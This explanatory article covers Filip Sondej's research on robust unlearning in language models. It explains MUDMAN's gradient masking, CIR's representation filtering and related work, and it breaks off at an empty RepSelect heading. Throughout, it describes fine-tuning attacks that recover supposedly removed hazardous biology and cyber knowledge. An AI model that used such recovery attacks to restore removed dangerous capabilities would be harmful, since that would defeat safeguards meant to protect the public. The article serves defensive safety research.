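# Filip Sondej's research on robust unlearning in language models, including MUDMAN

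## Filip Sondej and the test for whether unlearning has worked

Filip Sondej is a Polish AI safety researcher who works on machine unlearning, which means changing a language model after training so that it loses a chosen piece of knowledge or behaviour. Models learn from huge collections of text and absorb material that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which leaves the knowledge in the model. Unlearning aims to remove it, but Sondej's research starts from the finding that most unlearning does not. His research has produced three methods meant to do better: MUDMAN (June 2025), CIR (September 2025) and RepSelect (June 2026).

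Sondej studied cognitive science and computer science and then worked for some years on multi-agent AI safety (the risks that arise when several AI systems interact), according to Katedra Kognitywistyki's *Filip Sondej*, a staff page at the cognitive science department of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. Sondej is affiliated with that university on both method papers of 2025, *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* by Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) and *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* by Sondej and Yang (2025), but is listed as "Independent" on *RepSelect* by Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026). Yushi Yang of the University of Oxford is a co-author of all three. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that announced its change of name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), funded both the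 CIR work and RepSelect. On LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, Sondej lists interests in AI welfare and rights, mitigating AI conflict, and whether the reasoning a model writes out is faithful to how it reaches its answers.

### Making a model forget Paris

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its weights, together with fixed rules for combining them with an input text. Out comes a probability for every possible next word. Take the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability p after the first five words, its loss on that word is −log p: about 0.1 when p is 0.9, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training lowers the loss. For each weight, a procedure called backpropagation works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight moved slightly, and the collection of these slopes is the gradient. Training then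 moves every weight w a small step against its slope, with a learning rate η that sets the size of the step:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The weights are arranged in a stack of layers, each with two main parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately, and researchers think it stores much of the model's factual knowledge. Each of its thousands of neurons compares the incoming signal x with its own pattern k to produce a single number, the activation m = σ(k·x). The neuron then multiplies its output vector v by m and adds the result to the running signal. The function σ maps negative matches to zero or close to it, so a neuron whose pattern does not match adds little or nothing.

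Plain gradient-ascent unlearning is training run backwards. The developer collects a forget set, the texts that show what the model should lose, and steps with the slope instead of against it:

w ← w + η · ∂L_forget/∂w

The probability of "Paris" drops, but the model also gets worse at much else, because nothing in the formula protects its other abilities. Unlearning methods therefore also use a retain set, which contains texts on which the model should perform as before. A common method called Gradient Difference uses both sets and minimises −L_forget + α·L_retain, where α sets how heavily the retain texts count. Sondej's papers call any remaining damage to general performance "disruption".

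### Switched off but still there

Sondej's LessWrong progress report, *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, covers eight months and hundreds of small experiments with loss functions, deletions of neurons and weights, and ways of constraining backpropagation. Almost all of them raised the forget loss. But a fine-tuning attack, which trains the model further to recover what it lost, typically restored the forget accuracy almost at once. The report concludes that the capabilities were "merely hidden". Fast recovery alone is weak evidence for that, since a model can also learn a short list of facts quickly from scratch. Much of what follows is about finding stronger evidence.

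Sondej and colleagues hypothesize that unlearning stalls while the circuit, the group of weights that produces "Paris", is still intact. One easy way to make "Paris" less likely is to stop the circuit from activating, which can leave its weights almost unchanged. The inactive circuit then contributes nothing to the output, so small changes to its weights don't affect the loss. Their gradients fall to near zero, and training stops changing the weights.

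An attacker can restore a switched-off circuit that the unlearner can no longer reach, even though fine-tuning on the same sentence gives the same gradient with the opposite sign. At first the attacker can't reach the circuit either. But the weights that switched it off still have large gradients, and each of the attacker's steps partly reverses the change to them. The circuit starts to contribute again, and its own gradients return. Further unlearning steps push those weights in the opposite direction, so the circuit stays off and the unlearner still can't reach it.

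One result in the progress report fits the hypothesis. The experimenters located the unwanted circuit once, at the start, and kept unlearning that same circuit. Early in the run, this worked about as well as full meta-learning, which retrains a copy of the model on the forget set to keep the circuit active so that backpropagation can still reach it. Later, the initial location of the circuit seemed to go out of date.

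Sondej has also helped to look for this sort of masking inside models. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, presented at the EMNLP conference on language processing, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) examined direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular safety-training method that takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Andrew Lee and others had earlier attributed DPO's effect on abusive language to the damping of a few "toxic neurons". Yang and colleagues, now including Lee, tested that explanation in four models on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse. When they set only the toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activations, they reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's improvement.

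The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Their output vectors hardly changed (cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, where 1 means the same direction). Nearly all activations changed slightly, and between 52% and 58% of neurons wrote less in the toxic direction while the others wrote more. The neurons that wrote less fall into four groups, according to whether the output vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO. Copying the post-DPO activations of all four groups into the original Llama-3.1-8B lowered its toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.278, compared with 0.241 after DPO. In Mistral-7B, copying the activations lowered toxicity more than DPO did, to 0.138 compared with 0.191.

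Yang and colleagues read this as a sign that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that small disruptions anywhere in the model could expose them. They measured how thin the mask is well, but its fragility is an inference, because they ran no fine-tuning attack and studied preference training rather than unlearning. Given their results, the picture of one dormant circuit with one switch also looks too simple. The results also qualify a related claim by Sondej and colleagues, that backpropagation cannot update the weights on either side of an inactive neuron. This holds strictly only where σ returns exactly zero. In Llama, Gemma and Mistral, σ returns small negative values for negative inputs, which lets some gradient through.

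Dormancy may be only part of the explanation. In the progress report, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Italy is Rome", about 75% as strongly. Much of the effect apparently came from damage to how the model handles the word "capital", so an attacker could repair that damage with sentences that never mention France. This second explanation led to CIR and RepSelect, while dormancy led to MUDMAN's use of a retrained copy.

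### An attack with facts the test does not contain

Forget loss measured straight after unlearning is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. Researchers need to measure the unlearned model after an attack and compare it with the original model after the same attack. Without this baseline, a score of 40% could mean either that the unlearning held or that the attack was weak. Sondej and colleagues use this baseline, which is 43.5% on the biological part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that serves as a proxy for hazardous biological and cyber knowledge.

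The test also has to limit disruption, since a ruined model forgets everything. The MUDMAN experiments discard any run in which the retain loss rises by more than 0.05 or, on WMDP, any run in which general-knowledge accuracy drops by more than one percentage point. By 2026 Sondej and colleagues were instead limiting how far the model's word probabilities could drift from the original's on 128 encyclopedia passages. With every method, they train until the model reaches that limit, then run the attack.

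One gap remains. If the attacker trains on the very facts in the test, a good score afterwards may only show that the model learned them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, closed it. Their definition of removal uses a question that nobody could settle by guessing, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after ordinary training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The fact has gone if

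I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information: knowing the final weights gives no help at all in predicting Y. Had the true year been 1949, the weights would look no different.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They take a set of facts that do not help to predict one another, unlearn all of them, and split them into T and V. The attacker trains on T and the test is on V. Since T does not contain the answers in V, any that come back must have been in the weights all along. The facts came from four sources: the years of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions, a version of WMDP with overlapping questions taken out, and birthdays of people who do not exist. Each split held 157 questions, with four splits for the attacker and one for the test. The main model was Llama 3 8B. The unlearning methods were Gradient Difference,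 training on random wrong answers, and RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget texts. The score is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same attack)

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was above 88% with every method, at settings that lowered accuracy on the retain questions by at most 5%. This rate somewhat overstates recovery, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 60%, a model that knew nothing would still show a recovery rate of about 42%. Even allowing for guessing, the methods failed to remove the facts. The attack still recovered the event dates when RMU was made strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%.

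The results were different for the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. Recovery was then below 35% for Gradient Difference and for wrong answers, though still high for RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% at best after the same attack, so little or nothing was left after those two methods. This finding corrects an earlier one. The first version of the dataset listed some names twice with different birthdays, and on that data the attack had recovered the facts. After a conference reviewer's comments revealed the error, Deeb and Roger reran the experiment. They guess that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Whatever the cause, a benchmark that inserts facts and then removes them can make unlearning look better than it is, so Sondej and colleagues avoid such benchmarks.

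To check whether the attack finds knowledge that is certainly there, Deeb and Roger taught birthdays to only the first half of a model's layers, then froze those layers and unlearned with the second half. The facts had to be intact in the frozen layers. Accuracy on them fell to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%. A failed attack is less conclusive, because an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, and exposing some would then not expose the rest. The design is also hard to apply to skills, because a skill like coding does not divide into independent pieces.

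Sondej and colleagues did not run this test on MUDMAN, and their paper lists its absence as a limitation. Roger, in a comment on the progress report, wondered whether the attacks on MUDMAN had run for long enough, and Sondej promised a test like Deeb and Roger's for the next paper. The CIR experiments include such a test, in which the attacker trains on 80% of the facts and the evaluation uses the other 20%.

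Sondej and Yang also dispute what the 88% means. They made fifty unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack, and recorded the model's accuracy in each run when the retain loss was 0.1% above its starting value. The attack restored accuracy to that level at most, so it recovered nothing the model had lost before that point. They argue that near-total recovery should therefore be expected from methods with a 5% limit. The argument is plausible, but it compares two different measures, since Deeb and Roger's 5% is a drop in accuracy on retain questions and the 0.1% is a rise in loss. Deeb and Roger report results for limits looser than 5% but none for tighter ones, so their data cannot settle the point.

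### How much removal is enough

Roger also asked Sondej why ordinary refusal training wouldn't do if the aim is a model that never tries anything harmful. Sondej answered that suppression would be enough if it were robust, but that later changes to a model tend to break its refusals. Sondej then ranked three grades of success. The weakest is behavioural suppression. The middle grade is removal from the weights, which Sondej equates with resistance to low-effort attacks, and the highest is resistance to any fine-tuning attack. For harmful tendencies such as cruelty, Sondej aims for the middle grade and thinks the highest may be too much to ask.

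Removal ranks below resistance to every attack because a model that has never encountered a subject can still learn it from a textbook. The middle grade is also less strict than it looks. Deeb and Roger caution that facts may be hidden in scattered places, so a model could withstand low-effort attacks and still contain the information.

### Starting again with fresh weights

Another way to fix the same fault is to train a new model instead of cleaning the old weights. In distillation, the new model, called the student, is trained to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first showed that a model's outputs reveal little about what remains in its weights. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model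 until its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean again, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A student that started from random weights and imitated the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

The recipe follows from this: unlearn by any ordinary method, then distil the result into fresh weights. The student receives only what the teacher's outputs display, and most of the hidden capability stays behind. Because that means training a whole model again, Lee and colleagues also tried a partial version called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

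θ_perturbed = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

N is random noise and β is its scale. A larger α destroys more of the old weights, which makes the model more resistant but harder to repair. At its strongest, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computing and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training text. The results were weaker on WMDP with the two-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B. General-knowledge scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods struck a similar balance between forgetting and retaining. Lee and colleagues suspect there was too little distillation, since they could use only 0.015% of the original amount of text.

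In the progress report, Sondej calls the approach valuable for developers who have the computing power or who plan to distil anyway, for instance to get a smaller model. For others it takes too much computation, which Sondej and colleagues estimate to be on the order of the original pre-training. Sondej's main reply is that distillation does not remove the need for careful unlearning beforehand, because whatever the first step breaks in the teacher becomes part of the student's training data. An arithmetic experiment by Lee and colleagues supports this. The model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. RMU produced a poor teacher, with 62% accuracy on what it should have kept and 6.8% on what it should have lost, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method. The RMU teacher's student resisted relearning better than the teacher did, but less well than the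 students of the other methods.

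## MUDMAN: limiting which weights may change

MUDMAN, the first of Sondej's three methods, is an attempt to unlearn without damaging the model. Earlier methods mostly rely on retain training to repair whatever the unlearning breaks. In his progress report, Sondej argues against this because a developer has spent millions of dollars getting the weights right, so repairing them after careless changes takes a lot of computing and still misses some of the damage. Sondej and colleagues therefore restrict what the unlearning step can change. The name stands for Meta-Unlearning with Disruption Masking And Normalization, and the masking is the new part.

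### One round of the algorithm

MUDMAN works with two sets of weights: the main model w and an adversary a, which is a copy of the model that gets better at the forget set while the main model gets worse. One round has six steps:

1. Every n rounds, replace the adversary with a fresh copy of the main model: a ← w.
2. Compute the retain gradient g on a batch of retain texts, add it to a running average, r ← μ·r + (1 − μ)·g, and train the main model with that: w ← w − η₁·r.
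3. Train the adversary on a batch of forget texts: a ← a − η₂·∂L_forget/∂a.
4. Compute the unlearning gradient on the adversary, u = ∂L_unlearn/∂a, and divide it by its own length: u ← u/‖u‖.
5. Set to zero every entry of u whose sign differs from the sign of the same entry in r.
6. Apply what is left to the main model: w ← w − η₃·u.

L_unlearn is any loss that falls as the model gets worse at the forget texts. The simplest choice is −L_forget, which makes step 6 a restricted form of gradient ascent.

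The adversary is a copy of the model trained to be good at what the developer wants to remove. This training should reactivate the circuit that the main model has switched off, so that the adversary's gradient again points to the weights that need changing. The idea comes from model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and others introduced in 2017 to prepare a model for learning new tasks quickly. Unlearning researchers adapted it to prepare a model against an attacker who wants to retrain it. The MUDMAN experiments don't test the dormant-circuit explanation by examining the model's internals.

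Applying the adversary's gradient to the main model is an approximation. An exact calculation would also account for how the adversary's training would have changed if it had started from slightly different weights, which requires second derivatives. Finn and others had found that leaving this out does little harm to the results. The adversary also drifts away from the main model between copies, so its gradient gradually becomes less relevant, while a copy made too recently hasn't had time to reactivate anything. The choice of n balances these two problems. Standard MAML trains several copies and adds up their gradients before updating the main model. Sondej and colleagues got better results by training one copy for longer and alternating its updates with those of the main model.

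MUDMAN normalises the gradient because the gradient shrinks late in a run, which slows unlearning. A larger learning rate would not fix this, since it would also enlarge the early steps. The norm is computed over all the trained matrices together, because normalising each one separately could inflate the gradients of matrices that hardly matter.

Step 2 means that MUDMAN still trains on the retain set, like the methods it is meant to improve on. It differs from them in step 5, where it also uses the same running average r as a filter.

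### The mask on four weights

A positive gradient entry means the loss rises when that weight increases. If a weight's entries in the unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign, a single change to the weight can lower both losses. If the signs differ, a change that lowers the unlearning loss raises the loss on the retain texts, so the mask blocks it.

Take four weights with unlearning gradient u = (0.3, −0.6, 0.1, −0.4), retain gradient r = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3, −0.1) and a step of 0.1, and ignore normalisation. The unmasked update changes the weights by −0.1·u = (−0.03, 0.06, −0.01, 0.04). Multiplying each change by its retain slope and adding up gives the approximate change in retain loss:

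−0.006 + 0.030 − 0.003 − 0.004 = +0.017

All the harm comes from the second weight, the only one whose signs differ. Setting that entry to zero makes the sum −0.013, so the update now slightly improves the model on the retain texts.

The mask also weakens unlearning. By the same arithmetic, the unmasked update lowers the unlearning loss by 0.062 and the masked one by only 0.026, because the blocked weight was also the most useful one for unlearning. A-GEM, an older technique for teaching models new tasks without loss of old ones, looks better in this example. It removes from u only the component that runs against r, which leaves the retain loss unchanged and still lowers the unlearning loss by about 0.055. According to the progress report, A-GEM helped in practice, but not enough, and the stricter mask gave better results. One possible reason is that A-GEM lets a change to one weight raise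 the retain loss as long as changes to other weights offset it, so it depends on accurate sizes for all the slopes, while the mask depends only on their signs.

Sondej and colleagues overstate the mask's effect when they write that it "ensures all updates are non-disruptive". The calculations above use a linear approximation of the retain loss, which is accurate only for very small steps. If the loss curves upwards with a second derivative above 10 for each of these weights, the masked update raises it. Sondej and colleagues argue for selectivity on the grounds that a trained model's weights are already near their best values. Close to a minimum, the slopes are nearly zero and curvature accounts for most of the change in loss, so the mask protects least in the situation they describe.

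The signs also have to be right. A single batch of text gives a noisy estimate, so MUDMAN uses the running average. Suppose the average for some weight is 0.2, μ is 0.9, and one odd batch gives −0.5. The new average is 0.9·0.2 + 0.1·(−0.5) = 0.13, so the sign stays positive. Averaging doesn't help with abilities that the retain set doesn't cover, a weakness the mask shares with the repair it was meant to replace. Sondej and Yang later found that no mask on single weights prevents all damage, and CIR starts from that finding.

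### Only the first layer of each MLP

MUDMAN trains one matrix in each MLP and freezes the rest of the model. In the notation of the previous section, where a neuron's activation is m = σ(k·x) and its output vector is v, it trains the patterns k, not v. In newer models such as Llama, the output of a second matrix also multiplies the activation, and MUDMAN trains only the gate matrix, whose output goes through σ.

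The choice of the gate came from testing the alternatives. Changing the output vectors, or the two attention matrices that decide which positions in the text to read from (the queries and keys), caused a lot of general damage and little unlearning. Three other matrices were candidates, but training the gate helped most consistently. Freezing the others also saves memory. Besides the model itself, MUDMAN stores an adversarial copy, an unlearning gradient and a running retain gradient only for the trained matrices, so it needs less memory than ordinary training of the whole model.

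Sondej and colleagues think the first layer works best because only its weights can switch a neuron off, which then keeps an attacker from changing it. This is in tension with the reason for having an adversary, which is that switched-off circuits are a problem for unlearning, but both can be true because the same lack of gradient blocks the unlearner and the attacker. Some of MUDMAN's robustness would then come from disabling neurons rather than erasing what they hold, and the unchanged output vectors could still contain part of the knowledge. The paper has no test that distinguishes disabling from erasure.

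### Python, biology and the ablations

The experiments used the models Pythia-14M (14 million weights), SmolLM-135M (135 million) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion). One task was to remove a skill, writing Python. The forget set was Python functions, with comments removed so that the model would not unlearn English too, and the retain set was encyclopedia text. The other task was to remove knowledge of molecular biology. The forget set was texts on that subject (Pile-Bio), and the retain set was the rest of the Pile, a large general text collection.

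Unlearning methods are very sensitive to their settings, so a comparison can easily favour whichever method its inventors tuned best. To avoid this, Sondej and colleagues ran a separate automated search for each method's settings, with 500 trials per search on the two larger models and 800 on Pythia. Each trial ran unlearning with a fixed amount of compute, followed by the same fine-tuning attack, and the search selected for the highest forget loss after the attack. This design is fair and more careful than most, but it tunes every method against the same attack used to test it.

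MUDMAN beat their version of TAR, the strongest earlier method they tried, in all six combinations of model and task. In ablations, which removed one component at a time, removing the mask hurt most by far, and the mask accounted for most of the advantage over TAR. Removing the adversary or the normalisation usually hurt, but in some combinations the reduced version scored slightly better. The paper nevertheless concludes that "each of these components significantly improves unlearning robustness" across datasets and models. The ablations support that claim for the mask, but it is too strong for the adversary and the normalisation.

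Even the smaller differences are hard to judge. Each result is the average of the last 30 valid trials of a single search, and the error bars show the spread among those trials. By then the search has settled on similar settings, so the spread is a poor guide to how much a second search's result would differ. The version in these six comparisons also had a step that the published algorithm lacks, "adversary decay", which pulled the adversary's weights slightly towards the main model's in every round. Sondej and colleagues later dropped it because it was unreliable across datasets.

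The best evidence for normalisation comes from a separate test of unlearning Python code in Pythia. After 600 passes through the model for unlearning and 300 for the attack, the forget loss was 4.80 without normalisation and 8.51 with it. These losses mean that the model gave the correct next piece of code a probability of about 0.8% and 0.02% respectively, as a geometric average. The two other ways of normalising reached about 7.6, which is within the margin of error of 8.51. The benefit may be clearer here than in the main Pythia comparison because the unlearning phase was twice as long, and the gradients only shrink late in a run.

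Only Llama could be used for WMDP, because the smaller models did no better than guessing. Sondej and colleagues used Pile-Bio for both the unlearning and the attack, then tested the model on the benchmark's 1,273 biology questions. Llama initially answered about 45% correctly. The baseline scored 43.5% and guessing would score 25%, so no method could improve on the baseline by more than about 18 points. The best unlearning loss here pushes the model towards maximum uncertainty about the next word, instead of just making the right word unlikely. All three components helped, and the mask again helped the most.

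### The 40% gain over TAR

The paper's abstract, the progress report, and the abstract on the site of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS all claim that MUDMAN outperforms TAR by 40%. The quantity being compared isn't given in any of them, and the number doesn't appear in the paper's results section. It can't be 40 percentage points of WMDP accuracy, because that would put the model far below guessing. It could be a relative gain, either in the rise in forget loss or in the drop in accuracy, but these would mean very different things. If TAR had lowered WMDP accuracy by five points, for example, a 40% larger drop would be seven. The figure is best read as a claim that MUDMAN did better by an unknown amount.

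The comparison also used a modified version of TAR. Rishub Tamirisa and others published the original in 2024 as a way to make openly released models resistant to tampering. It first scrambles the model's internal activations on harmful text, then applies meta-learning. Sondej and colleagues left out the first stage and rebuilt the second as a single loop like MUDMAN's. This is a reasonable way to test what the mask adds to meta-learning, but it doesn't show that MUDMAN beats the original TAR. The paper lists the missing stage among its limitations.

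The attack was mild, too. It used plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate, and for WMDP it ran for 240 passes, or about 120 updates if each takes one forward and one backward pass. Sondej and colleagues also tried attacking with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights attached to the model, but dropped it because the results varied too much. The variation probably arose because some of the added weights happened to have favorable starting values. Dropping LoRA is reasonable for comparing methods, but a real attacker could make several attempts and keep the most successful one. The experiments did not include prompting attacks, such as jailbreaks or worked examples placed in the prompt.

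### What did not work

The paper and the progress report both describe the failed methods at length. Most of these trials used the 14-million-weight model and the Python task, and many tested a component alone, without an adversary, so some of the ideas might do better in other settings.

One family of methods aimed to prevent an attacker from making the model relearn what it had unlearned. The update to a weight is the product of the signal coming in and the gradient coming back, so if either is zero, the weight doesn't change. Sondej and colleagues tried silencing the signal that passes between layers, turning the neurons' output vectors so that they no longer affected the loss, and adjusting the MLPs so that gradients cancelled. Ordinary backpropagation with a good filter worked better than all of these.

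They also tried to remove the knowledge directly, without backpropagation. Deleting neurons that were active on the forget texts but not on the retain texts worked poorly. Deleting single weights, chosen by the activity on both sides of them, worked much better, which suggests that whole neurons are too coarse a target. Even so, it was less effective than using backpropagation.

Other attempts addressed the worry that unlearning might drown out a capability instead of erasing it. Allowing only changes that shrink the weights did not help. According to the paper, this idea is flawed because an untrained network has many large weights but no capabilities. Changing the loss was more useful. A model can make "Paris" less likely by raising its score for "Lyon", which leaves the original association intact. The alternative loss lowers the score of "Paris" relative to the average score of all words.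 It sometimes beat the standard loss, but not reliably across datasets.

The most productive family of methods limited which weights could change, and MUDMAN's mask came out of this work. One version changed only a tunable percentage of weights, chosen because changing them would harm the forget task a lot and the retain task little. The best percentage was around 50, which is about the share of weights whose unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign. Simply selecting weights by that sign rule therefore worked as well, with nothing to tune. More surprisingly, keeping a running average helped for the retain gradient but made no difference for the unlearning gradient. Unlearning seems to require an accurate estimate of what would damage the model, but only a much rougher one of what would damage the target.

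Changing the adversary helped little. Using several adversaries worked no better than using one with the same amount of compute, probably because each had to learn the same things. A LoRA adversary, which needs fewer resources because it reuses the main model's weights, was usually worse than a full copy but sometimes close. Sondej and colleagues later used a LoRA adversary in RepSelect, while CIR has none.

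Sondej concluded from the whole search that backpropagation is already very good at finding which weights matter, and that most attempts to improve on it made things worse. Besides meta-learning, the only change that reliably helped was applying its weight updates more selectively.

### Roger's objections to the experiments

Fabien Roger, Deeb's co-author, commented on the progress report soon after it appeared. Roger liked the list of negative results and the use of scores measured after the attack, but had doubts about several of the experiments.

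Roger was suspicious of a plot comparing ordinary unlearning with masked unlearning. The retain loss climbs steeply in the ordinary run, but well-chosen settings should keep it almost flat, and a badly tuned baseline would make the mask look better than it is. Sondej agreed that a lower unlearning rate would have let the retain training nearly keep up, though the run would have taken much longer. Sondej acknowledged that the plot, which was separate from the main comparisons, might mislead, and suggested claiming instead that the mask reaches the same unlearning, for the same damage, with less compute. Sondej was also unsure whether comparisons should hold compute, disruption or the amount of unlearning constant. When developing methods, Sondej had found it most useful to skip retain training, stop at a small fixed amount of disruption, and see which method had unlearned most.

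Roger also doubted meta-learning in general, because such methods tend to be weak against attacks not simulated in training. Roger expected adding random noise to the weights, as UNDO does, to work better when the attack is unknown and the stakes are high. Sondej replied that meta-learning had seemed fairly general in these experiments, but had not checked this rigorously. Sondej added that newer experiments were going well without it.

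Roger questioned the small drop in WMDP accuracy. The loss on Pile-Bio had risen by about 0.3, so the typical probability of the right next word had fallen by about a quarter. Roger would have expected a model damaged that much on biology to do worse on the WMDP questions. Sondej agreed: "I also found the accuracy drop underwhelming." Sondej attributed it to the method still not being selective enough and to Pile-Bio having little overlap with the facts in WMDP. The small overlap also weakens the attack, because texts that barely cover the tested facts are a poor way to restore them. The WMDP result is therefore weak evidence for or against MUDMAN, since the method removed little and the attack was a weak test of whether what it had removed could be recovered.

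In the same reply, Sondej shared early results from a newer technique with a more targeted forget set. WMDP accuracy fell from 40% to 28% with almost no rise in retain loss, and without any retain training. Sondej wrote that the main trick was to remove irrelevant representations from the activations before computing the gradients.

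## CIR and RepSelect: leaving shared representations alone

MUDMAN's mask filters a finished weight update one weight at a time. CIR and RepSelect instead filter the quantities used to compute the update, because the gradients for different facts can overlap heavily. In Llama-3.2-1B, Sondej and Yang found a cosine similarity of 0.84 between the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" and the gradient for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". They describe this as unlearning Madrid 84% as strongly as Paris, but the number compares only the directions of the two gradients, and they ran no unlearning to get it. Still, if the gradients are about equally long, a small step that weakens the first fact would weaken the second nearly as much.

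The overlap depends heavily on a sentence's wording. The Paris fact overlaps with its English version by 54% in German and 48% in Spanish, but only 16% in Russian. Sentences about what salt or diamond contains overlap by 7–10%. Sondej and Yang attribute the German and Spanish results to similar-looking words, but that doesn't explain why Portuguese, which also spells "capital" and "Paris" as English does, overlaps by just 4%. Still, most of the gradient evidently concerns things other than France, such as the word "capital" and the sentence pattern.

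### Why the damage comes in stripes

Take one weight matrix W in an MLP, with input activation a and output z = Wa. Backpropagation delivers the output gradient g = ∂L/∂z, which measures how the loss responds to each entry of z. The slope for the weight in row i and column j is then g_i·a_j, so the gradient of the whole matrix at one position in the text is

∂L/∂W = g aᵀ

The cosine similarity of two such gradients is the cosine similarity of their activations times that of their output gradients. Two sentences with nearly the same a and g therefore produce nearly the same update, even if they state different facts. A large a_j enlarges the update to every weight in column j, and a large g_i does the same for row i, so damage to other facts appears in the matrix as stripes along rows and columns.

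Sondej and Yang illustrate this on a slice of one matrix. They used "The capital of Italy is Rome" to decide which changes to block, then compared the damage to the Madrid fact with the effect on a paraphrase, "France's capital is Paris", which ought to be unlearned too. When they blocked single weights, the damage was 33% of the effect on the paraphrase. Rome and Madrid shared stripes but not the same weights within them, so a mask based on Rome failed to prevent much of the harm to Madrid. Blocking whole rows and columns cut the ratio to 5%. The example covers only one slice and three capitals, but the reason for the stripes applies to any weight matrix.

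### CIR

Blocking a column amounts to deleting one entry of the activation. This is still too coarse, because an activation holds more representations than it has entries, so each entry contributes to several of them. CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations) removes directions instead. It finds them with principal component analysis, which subtracts the mean from a large set of activations and takes the direction along which they vary most as the first component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The assumption is that whatever recurs across many texts is unlikely to be specific to one fact.

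Suppose the activation for France is (10, 1, 0) and the one for Spain is (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99. Remove the first direction, which they share, and (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are left, with no overlap at all. In general, for components v₁ to v_k, CIR removes the part of a that lies along the mean, giving a′, and then computes

a_pure = a′ − Σᵢ (a′·vᵢ)vᵢ

It treats g the same way and builds the update from the two purified vectors. Sondej and Yang chose 24 components for activations and 36 for output gradients, though anything from 12 to 48 worked about equally well. They compute the components on the forget set and recompute them after every pass through it.

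CIR also has its own loss. Lowering the score of the right answer stopped the model from recalling it, but the model could still recognise it among multiple-choice options. Sondej and Yang therefore attack the MLP outputs directly:

L = max(0, out · out_original) / (average squared length of the original outputs)

The loss reaches zero once the new output is at right angles to the old one. This loss is adapted from Circuit Breakers, a 2024 method by Andy Zou and others that applies a similar loss to the residual stream, the running signal that attention and the MLPs both add to. Targeting the MLP outputs before they join the residual stream improved the trade-off between unlearning and disruption by 40%.

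The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and the WMDP questions it could answer better than chance, 144 on biology and 203 on cybersecurity. After an attack with facts outside the test, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios exaggerate CIR's advantage because the baselines achieved almost nothing. The model starts at about 64% on biology and guessing gives 25%, so the largest meaningful drop is about 39 points. The best baseline therefore lowered biology accuracy by half a point or less, and a drop of one point would have halved the ratio.

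The claim that CIR also disrupts the model 30 times less has a different problem. The 30 is the ratio of two limits that Sondej and Yang chose, not a measured result. They stopped CIR when the loss on encyclopedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed the baselines a 3% rise because no baseline lowered accuracy by more than one point under the tighter limit. The looser limit favours the baselines, so CIR's lead is real.

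Another group, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), later tested CIR in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They ran the MLP loss with and without CIR's filter to separate their effects. They also added their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the top components before computing the loss. The table shows percent accuracy on held-out facts after the attack. "Years" is Deeb and Roger's set of twentieth-century event dates.

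| Forget set | Original model, no attack | MLP loss alone | With CIR | With CIR and MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 58.8 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 55.8 | 37.2 | 31.6 |
| Years | 68.4 | 51.5 | 39.4 | 30.9 |

The filter accounts for most of the robustness. It also caused far less disruption, as the loss on encyclopedia text rose by 1% or less with CIR and by 13–36% without it. This is the best evidence for CIR because it comes from people with no stake in the method. Combined with the RMU loss, however, CIR lowered accuracy after the attack by only two to four points on the WMDP sets, though by 27 on Years. Xiao and colleagues say that adding MCU to CIR beats every other combination, but in their full results CIR does better on cybersecurity (28.5%) with sharpness-aware minimisation, an older technique that trains the model to withstand small weight changes.

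### RepSelect

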